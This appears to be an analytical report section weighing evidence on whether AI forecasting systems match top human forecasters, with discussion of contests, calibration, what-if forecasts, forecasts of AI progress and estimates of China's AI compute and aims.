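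A week after FRI's announcement, Good Judgment attacked it in *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but several of its objections are sound. It points out that the AI systems keep improving while the human score still dates from 2024. It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss and revise theirs. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. FRI did use the median of the individual forecasts (39 people took part, according to Dominus), which gives the human side some of the benefit of a group, but taking a median doesn't let one forecaster point out a fact the others have missed.

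FRI promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears to have published no results by early December. Alexander was still citing the July announcement on 19 November. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest with live updates, arguing that another single round would start going out of date immediately.

Another objection is that some of the test questions are unlike those that matter for policy. Two of FRI's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment replies that a sports database and a climate record would help a lot in answering these, whereas its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. Alur and colleagues, AI developers at the investment firm Bridgewater, similarly complain that ForecastBench has included chess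 players' ratings and the Metaculus contest has included podcast rankings, neither of which matters much for policy.

In its developers' own tests, the AIA Forecaster was as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench, but slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 harder questions from busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the market's on the harder questions gave better results than the market alone, so the system had information that the market price lacked. Still, anyone who could use only one of the two should have chosen the market price.

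### How much of the skill belongs to the market?

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see a recent market price before they answer. Good Judgment objects that a system could score well by repeating this price with small changes. It cites an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

Dominus's reanalysis, the most thorough attempt so far to measure the problem, covers 527 entries that each had at least 50 settled market questions. 442 of them did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests.

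The correction matters because a search through hundreds of forecasters will turn up some lucky ones. Dominus found 90 entries whose true difference from the market could plausibly be zero. Without the correction, the test wrongly declares about 2.5% of such entries, or about two of the 90, better than the market. Two entries passed the uncorrected test at that level, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

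Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve a test of their own because other people had named them before the analysis began. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI had named Cassi for doing well on this leaderboard. Testing the top entry on much the same results that put it at the top makes it easy to mistake luck for skill.

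The test's adjusted scores compare forecasters with the market price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes the benchmark as the price they were shown, which was from ten days earlier. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched or beaten the price they were shown and still lost to the later one. The later price is also harder for the leaders to beat, so the finding that nobody beat the market doesn't quite establish that nobody improved on the price they saw.

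A simpler comparison avoids this mismatch. Dominus estimates that a forecaster who always repeated the older price would score 70.9% on the Brier Index.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.9. The first two rows come from FRI's own models, which it runs twice on the same questions, with and without the price. The models did little better without the price than a forecaster who says 50% every time. Seeing the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher still by copying it exactly.

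That is a serious warning for anyone who wants a forecast about a rival's secret AI programme, because there is no price to copy. But these baseline models lack the leading systems' tools for finding evidence. Nobody has published the same paired test for Cassi or its closest competitors, so we don't know how much accuracy they would lose without a price.

Critics of AI forecasters also have to explain why the humans should get credit for beating a market price that they could see too. All 90 market questions in the human round included the price, and one superforecaster wrote in their reasoning that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Dominus adds that a forecast close to the market price wasn't necessarily copied from it. About half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where any competent forecaster would end up close to the market.

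(The index itself can mislead anyone who compares dates. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. FRI adds each forecaster's lead over the market to the market's average error across all the questions, and that average had risen by over a third as harder questions came in.)

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, the market-implied chance of a rate cut was in the low 90s and the AI went below 90%, while the superforecasters stayed at 100%. The Fed did cut rates, but one success at 100% is weak evidence of better judgment, since someone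 who always said 100% would also have been right. The AI's explanation does show how a system can match a market without adding any information to what the market already reflects.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest, FutureEval, that avoids several of these problems. Ten professionals with strong records on the platform (the "Pros") answer a random sample of the questions that the bots answer. They make new forecasts each season, so the bots are never compared with two-year-old human forecasts. The Pros can see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hides these forecasts from the bots so they can't copy them, although a bot that searches the web may still find a market price on a similar question.

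Metaculus picks the ten bots with the best results on other questions and combines their forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. It does the same for the Pros. For a yes-or-no question on which the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the two teams' probabilities of a "no". A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −1.25 would mean they gave it about 69%.

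Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, sets the latest result beside the earlier ones.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

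The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935, assuming Metaculus used a standard t-test. The results for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are based on 93 and 99 questions, respectively. The improvement between those two seasons is far too large to be due to chance, but the further change from −1.25 to −0.26 could easily be (p = 0.784). So the bots caught up sometime between mid-2025 and early 2026, and there is no evidence yet that they are pulling ahead.

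Good Judgment wrote in a July article that the Metaculus Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That was fair for most seasons up to mid-2025, but it became outdated when Metaculus published its spring analysis in September.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If each side had an even chance of winning each question, a split that uneven would occur only about one time in a hundred. The Pros were probably a little better on a typical question, but lost most of their average lead on a smaller number of questions where the bots were much closer to the truth. A government may care more about avoiding a few bad misses than about small gains elsewhere, in which case the 64% figure understates how well the bots did.

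The bots' results also varied by question format. In spring they were ahead on numerical questions (+3.47) but behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple choice (−5.02). The samples are small, and Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. Still, most forecasts that a government would want about a rival are yes-or-no.

Ranked individually, the best humans still beat every bot. In spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot. In summer only four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Cassi, the system that later ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, finished behind all ten Pros in spring. It scored only slightly below the lowest Pro, and its developers have since updated it.

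Bots differ widely in accuracy, so a government's choice of bots matters a great deal. In summer the team of the top ten scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the top bots had been in 2024. An adviser who says "AI forecasters" match the best humans is describing a small group of top bots, most of them specialised systems. Alexander thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these systems and will catch up with top humans by the end of 2026.

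The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal tournament open to both people and bots. An AI won it for the first time in summer 2026, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On 20 August, shortly before the end, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places.

De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches. They deserve more caution than the contest with the Pros because most people who enter the Cup answer only some of the questions, whereas a bot can answer all of them. One of Metaculus's simpler bots came 33rd among more than 1,100 entrants in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group.

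### Is 90% really 90%?

Calibration needs a separate check, because a government that acts when a probability passes some threshold depends on the number itself.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) provides the most detailed recent figures. Nel tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which closed in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Nel gave the models each question with its rules and told them to be well calibrated, but does not mention giving them a search tool.

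Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but it was still overconfident at both ends of the scale. It gave 20 events a probability of at least 90%, averaging about 95%, and 14 of them happened. It gave 36 events less than 10%, averaging 5%, and seven of them happened. A government with a threshold of 80% would have acted on all 20 forecasts in the first group and been wrong on six of them, when the forecasts implied about one error. Claude's Brier score was 0.227, barely better than the 0.240 it would have scored by giving every event the base rate of 40%. The other four models scored worse than that baseline.

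Nel reports far larger errors for some of those models, but part of the difference probably comes from misread instructions. The instructions asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% only once in 300 questions, although the correct answer was "no" for 60% of them. It often seems to have given the probability of whichever answer it chose, so "no, 95%" was recorded as a 95% chance of "yes".

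Other figures in the same paper support this reading. When GPT-5.2 apparently gave an event a probability of 90% or more, the event happened only 34% of the time, but its yes-or-no answers at that level of confidence were right about 72% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures are 31% and 85%. Both models were overconfident by either measure, but by much less than the headline results suggest. Nel's conclusion that longer reasoning makes calibration worse is also doubtful, because it depends heavily on GPT-5.2's results.

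Alur and colleagues found the opposite problem in their own system, whose forecasts were too close to 50%. The two results are compatible, because their system could search for evidence but gave it too little weight, while Nel's models had little evidence and were overconfident. Moving forecasts away from 50% would correct the first problem but make an overconfident model worse. A government therefore can't apply one system's correction to another, and would have to recheck the correction whenever the developers changed the underlying model.

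These figures are a year old, and FRI's announcement of parity contains no calibration results for the 2026 systems. Their accuracy scores still put a rough limit on how miscalibrated they could be. Saying 95% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.0625 to a forecast's expected Brier score, more than three times the superforecasters' lead over the market. A system that routinely made such errors couldn't have matched the superforecasters, but it could still make them on a particular kind of question if such questions were rare enough.

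Systems that rely on market prices will also inherit the markets' calibration, which is mostly good. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts from four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

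### Geopolitics is only part of the average

None of these contests compares AI with top human forecasters on geopolitical questions alone. FutureEval mixes geopolitics with business, sport, science and a dozen other subjects. ForecastBench takes some questions from conflict data but reports them as part of a larger group. Nel gives results by subject, but the "World" category has only six questions, of which Claude got three right.

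Bots and human forecasters can tie on average and still differ widely on one subject. For example, if 15 of the 99 questions in the spring contest had been about geopolitics, and the bots had trailed by 15 points on those, nearly as badly as in 2025, a lead of just 1.2 points on the other 84 would have produced the actual result of −1.25. The bots could also have been ahead on geopolitics and behind elsewhere.

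Publishing the scores for those 15 questions wouldn't settle the matter either. If scores on them varied as much as in the spring contest as a whole, the 95% interval would be plus or minus about ten points. Narrowing it to plus or minus three would take around 140 geopolitical questions answered by both the bots and the humans. Metaculus could collect that many over several seasons, but the bots would change in the meantime.

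The indirect evidence is mixed. The language models that forecast the Middle East war did worse on political signalling than on economic shocks, but people also find political signals hard to read, and the study had no human forecasters for comparison. De Neufville describes an AI forecaster that read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board to answer a single question. Few human forecasters would do that. The ability to read everything in any language should help most in countries that the English-language press neglects.

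The contests also favour questions that settle quickly. Every question in the spring FutureEval contest had to be settled within about five months. On ForecastBench, 33 of the 90 market questions from the human round of July 2024 were still open two years later, so the scores leave out the longest-range forecasts. But many AI race decisions depend on what a rival will do over several years.

An official can therefore reasonably expect a leading AI forecaster to do about as well as a top human on questions like whether a parliament will pass a chip subsidy by March. But the contests provide no track record for either AI or human forecasters on questions like whether a rival will keep to an agreement until 2030. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment recommends using superforecasters and AI together, which would at least show officials where the two disagree.

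## Does that accuracy carry over to what-if questions and to AI progress?

The best AI forecasters match top human forecasters on plain questions about whether something will happen. But a race decision usually depends on what the rival will do if the government acts, and often on how fast AI will improve.

### If export controls tighten

Suppose a government wants to tighten its export controls on AI chips but fears that its rival will respond by speeding up. A plain forecast gives the chance that the rival speeds up this year, P(S). A conditional forecast gives the chance that it speeds up in the futures where the controls tighten, P(S | T). A causal forecast gives the chance that it speeds up if the government tightens the controls regardless of other circumstances. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the standard notation for this, which here would be P(S | do(T)).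 The government needs the causal forecast and another for leaving the controls unchanged.

The conditional forecast can mislead because something else may cause both the controls and the speed-up. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a military crisis this year. In a crisis, the controls tighten four times in five, and the rival speeds up four times in five whether they tighten or not. Without a crisis, the controls tighten one time in five and the rival speeds up one time in five, again whatever the controls do. The controls therefore have no effect on the rival at all. Out of 100 possible futures:

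| | Controls tighten | Controls stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 20 futures; rival speeds up in 16 | 5 futures; rival speeds up in 4 |
| No crisis | 15 futures; rival speeds up in 3 | 60 futures; rival speeds up in 12 |
| Total | 19 of 35, or 54% | 16 of 65, or 25% |

The chance of a speed-up is 35% with or without tighter controls, the same as the plain forecast. The conditional forecasts differ because tighter controls are more common in a crisis, when the rival is likely to speed up anyway. An official who compared 54% with 25% would wrongly conclude that the controls double the risk. Even if the controls cut the chance of a speed-up by ten points, with or without a crisis, the conditional forecasts would be 44% and 25%, and the controls would still appear to raise the risk. Checking the forecasts against events wouldn't reveal the mistake, because 54% is a perfectly calibrated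 answer to the conditional question.

One remedy, which Alexander heard from people at FRI, is to build the causal forecast from conditional ones. The forecaster estimates the chance of a speed-up with a crisis and without one, then weights the two estimates by how likely each case is. In the example, the result is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%, with or without the controls. Ten such background factors, each either present or absent, would make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but would only increase the computing cost for an AI forecaster. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

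The method depends on someone listing the right factors. If the shared cause is a secret intelligence report, an outside system will leave it out. The list also has to exclude the consequences of the decision. Suppose the rival responds to the controls by raising its chip subsidies, which let it speed up. A forecaster who held the subsidies constant would remove part of the effect the government wanted to measure.

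Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggested a shortcut of asking the AI for the causal answer directly, even though nobody can grade it. The experts Scott Alexander later consulted weren't excited by the idea.

### Replaying the same world

If the controls tighten, nobody can observe how the year would have gone had they stayed the same. Conditional forecasts are easier to check, but only when the condition comes true. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on plain ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

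FRI turned to Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can save a game, change exactly one thing and play both versions onward. In the game, rival powers found cities, develop technology, negotiate and fight. In a first paper in June 2026, Lee, Merrill and Karger tried two changes, switching one power's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury, but they describe these trials as demonstrations. They also tested forecasts that involved no such change, and these got worse the further ahead they looked. The average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

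A much larger test followed in November, in a second paper with the same main title. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) played eight games to turn 60 and then replayed each one 1,000 times with different random events. If something happened in 300 of the 1,000 replays, its probability was about 30%. This let them compare each forecast with that probability instead of a single yes-or-no outcome.

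Each of 24 language models made a forecast from a report on the game at turn 60, then made a new one after being given one fact about later turns. When the fact should have shifted the probability by more than five points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved by the wrong amount, so on average they would have done about as well by keeping their first forecast.

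After the update, the models' average squared error was 0.119, which corresponds to missing the true probability by about 34 percentage points. A crude rule that left out the new fact and used the average for similar questions in the other games missed by about 25 points, and no model did better.

Most of this error came from the models' estimates of the plain probability, before the new fact was added. Someone who knew the true plain probability and ignored the new fact would have missed by only about 12 points. The models were bad at forecasting the game in general, so the test is weaker evidence about what-if reasoning than the headline result suggests. The crude rule also had an advantage, since it used the outcomes of other games, which the models hadn't seen. The researchers ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings wherever they could, so the specialised systems at the top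 of the leaderboards might do better.

The fact revealed in each Freeciv question had happened in the game and was not a change made by the researchers, so the questions tested conditional forecasts. Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts with a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. The models had to predict new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but that is a low bar. When there was no vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that anyone could have run on the same report.

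The vaccine questions were easier than a question about export controls in one important way. The researchers told the models that the vaccine cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%, and nobody can give a forecaster an equivalent figure for the effect of a chip ban on a foreign leadership. A foreign leadership can also anticipate a government's next move, which a virus can't do. Freeciv does include rival powers, but they follow fixed rules, and according to the June paper, skill at predicting them may not carry over to adaptive, human-like adversaries. A full-scale causal test with such adversaries would be much more useful to a government, but FRI hasn't published one.

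Until it does, the Freeciv result is a reason to trust an AI's what-if forecast more on the direction of an effect than on its size. But a government deciding whether to tighten controls needs to know the size, because controls that raise the chance of a speed-up from 35% to 37% may well be worth it, while controls that raise it to 70% probably aren't.

### The record on AI progress

In the replayed games, the models also underestimated quantities that can grow very fast. Lee and colleagues asked them for a range of values for quantities such as a power's number of cities, including a figure that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time. Outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. When the researchers tested models on American measles records from 1928 to 1962, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the equivalent figure 82% of the time. AI progress can also be very fast, and human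 forecasters have underestimated it too.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and other areas. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to settle. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. Both groups greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

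*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared later forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous maths problems that each carry a $1 million award. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Company leaders came closest, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right, however, to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

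Even people who measure AI capabilities have underestimated how fast they improve. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best model at the time could do the same for tasks of about five hours. Within two months, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

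There is much less evidence about machine forecasters. The clearest case is from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, according to Alexander. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had solved one, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, after 88 hours of work (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran the checks the next day and confirmed it. The AI researcher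 Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Some low forecasts on such questions reflected the criteria for a solution more than AI's abilities. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives a 2% chance that AI will help solve a Millennium Problem by 2027, and 40% by 2030. He took "solved" to mean accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes and requires a two-year wait after publication. In early December 2026 the prizes for the new solutions were still unclaimed, so his 2% may prove a good forecast for the question as he read it. But an official who took it as the chance that AI could do the mathematics would have been badly wrong. Similarly,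 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median date of December 2035, but that question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Bad luck or bad calibration?

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and a forecaster whose 5% events never happened would be badly calibrated too. People also remember the surprises and rarely write articles about the nineteen events that didn't happen. Misses about AI tend to share a cause. If AI as a whole moves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue will all be too low, so five misses may count for little more than one.

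A single miss is still evidence of poor calibration. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the forecasters are badly calibrated about AI, so that events they rate at 5% happen 30% of the time. Such an event is six times as likely if the forecasters are badly calibrated as if they are well calibrated, so when one happens, the official should raise that 10% to 40%. This is well short of proof, but it is a good reason to question the next 5% forecast.

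The direction of the errors also suggests that bad luck doesn't explain them. Well-calibrated forecasters should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, but over several years superforecasters have mostly been surprised by how fast AI progressed.

People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, recruited mainly through an AI newsletter and social media, who forecast AI benchmark results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were slightly too high on a well-known coding test (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). So AI progress can be predicted to some extent, at least over one year and on benchmarks with a visible trend.

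Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that forecasts of this kind also confuse benchmarks with real work. Using internal figures from OpenAI and Google, he calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks overstates the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success in the companies' actual research by a factor of 33 to 41.

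That gap matters in a race because a government worries about how much a rival's AI speeds up the rival's research, and benchmark scores are a poor guide to that. Even an accurate forecast of the rival's scores could make the government greatly overestimate how far ahead the rival is.

### Good on technology, worse on politics

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI capabilities have done worse on politics and culture. His main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021. It correctly predicted chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, AI agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. It also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and neither happened as described. *AI 2027* later predicted that China would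 centralise its AI labs and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. (How well outsiders can judge China's aims is a separate matter.)

Nardo attributes this to fairly steady trends in capabilities, which a forecaster can extend if willing to believe the result. Forecasters have no such trend for predicting whether the United States and China will negotiate or race. He adds that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doesn't include political reactions in its models.

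His evidence is a handful of predictions by him and his colleagues, and nobody has scored them against a comparison group. Still, Epoch AI's survey fits the pattern. The respondents who were so close on FrontierMath expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters show roughly the opposite pattern, with their best results on politics and some of their worst on AI. Forecasting an AI race takes both kinds of skill. An AI forecaster might combine them, since it can read both benchmark tables and political news, but no published test shows that any system does.

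### When one forecast contains three

Suppose a government wants to know the chance that its rival will build an AI able to do most AI research, put the nation's computing power behind it, and keep going when export controls tighten. Call these steps A, B and C. The first is a technical development, the second a political choice and the third a reaction to someone else's move. The chance of all three is

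P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

If the forecaster gives 50% at each of the three steps, the combined forecast is 12.5%. If the right figure at each step is 70%, the combined forecast should be 34%. Three moderate errors of 20 points make the combined forecast too low by a factor of almost three.

How badly the errors compound depends on whether they are related. If each 50% estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, the right figure for each lies between 33% and 75%. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the combined forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of about two, a range of 6% to 25%. If all three errors go the same way, the range is 4% to 42%. Errors about AI are likely to be related. A forecaster who underestimates how capable the rival's system will be will probably also underestimate how much its leaders will want to back it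 and how reluctant they will be to stop.

The second and third steps are also conditional forecasts, the kind that gave models trouble in Freeciv. Replacing them with unconditional forecasts can cause large errors. Suppose the technical breakthrough has a 30% chance, and the rival has a 20% chance overall of pooling its computing power. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance that both happen. But if a breakthrough would raise the chance of pooling to 50%, the chance of both is actually 15%.

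Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI forecasters for the probability of a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, which would require several such steps. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. The blogger, whose own movement is putting money and energy into such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for these systems to answer well, but admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his views. The agreement between the two systems is weak support for their answer, since they probably relied on much the same sources and could share errors. If the 1% comes from multiplying the probabilities of three steps, and each is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true figure is about 3.4%. The treaty would still be unlikely, but a government would have more than three times as much reason to spend money on the verification technology.

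## Can a forecast reveal what a rival state intends to do with AI?

An AI that could do most AI research would need enormous computing power, and outsiders can photograph the buildings that house the computers. These photographs are evidence of a rival's capability, or what it could do. They don't show its intentions, including whether its leaders would commit the nation's resources to such a system or keep going when export controls tighten. A rival may hide its intentions. It may also have no settled plan for a forecast to reveal, because its ministries and companies disagree or its leaders haven't decided.

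### What outsiders can count

Public evidence can reveal a lot about AI capability. For example, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written by Cottier and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, mainly from commercial satellite images.

AI chips give off a lot of heat, so buildings full of them need extensive cooling. The researchers used the type, size and number of cooling units at each building to estimate how much heat they could remove, and therefore how much computing equipment the building could support. They left out one zone of the campus because its buildings, though nearly identical from the outside, have few cooling towers. The other four buildings could support 286 megawatts of equipment. The researchers looked for water vapour above the towers and for coloured "ghosts"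 around the fans, which appear in the images when the blades are moving, and concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

Satellite images can't show the chips themselves, so the next step relied on estimates of Huawei's chip sales and an assumed delay of four months between sale and use. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips. Together they have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range.

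This kind of work also produces forecasts that anyone can check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that another building, under construction in August, will be running in February 2028, since earlier ones took about two years from shell to operation. A photograph taken then can show whether the projection was right. Some conclusions hold even if a rival conceals a good deal. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is in short supply in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire usable supply in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

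Estimates of capability can still differ widely. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published figures for China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. In July, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relayed a report that the Chinese company Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt site and switched part of it on. That is almost six times the power of the buildings running at Horinger, yet Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Both accounts could be true if most of Z.ai's site was still empty, and more images would help show whether it was.

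Capability also depends on more than buildings. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose performance in January 2025 came as a surprise. They think small shifts in money, talent or supplies can produce breakthroughs that intelligence agencies focused on governments will miss.

### Does Beijing want AGI?

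Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. People who argue that the United States should race often assume that China's government is trying to build AGI first. But many China specialists think Beijing mainly wants its factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI.

Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want AI to boost a wide range of industries and services, which is the purpose of the national "AI Plus" programme. The spending figures in his testimony fit this view. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Froman adds in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that China installed about 295,000 industrial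 robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in US factories.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is racing to build AGI, concluded that the sceptic had the better case. The "AGI" projects funded by China's industry ministry aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips, and the ministry grouped AGI with humanoid robots and the metaverse. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years, but spread it across chips, robotics, new materials and much else.

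Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government that badly wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips would also spend less than its rival and make the most of cheap, efficient models. Chan attributes China's focus on efficiency and adoption partly to a shortage of chips and capital.

The opposing view is that wide use and AGI are parts of one strategy. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the Party now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. Part of its evidence is a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty, which is better evidence of Alibaba's views than of the Party's. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, make the more interesting argument that China sees "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots, drones and vehicles, as a path to AGI. At least one company leader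 sees it that way. In ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the head of Z.ai describes giving an AI "brain" hands and feet so that it can act in the world and learn from the results. If the government shares this theory, the robots Froman mentions are evidence for an AGI programme, not against one.

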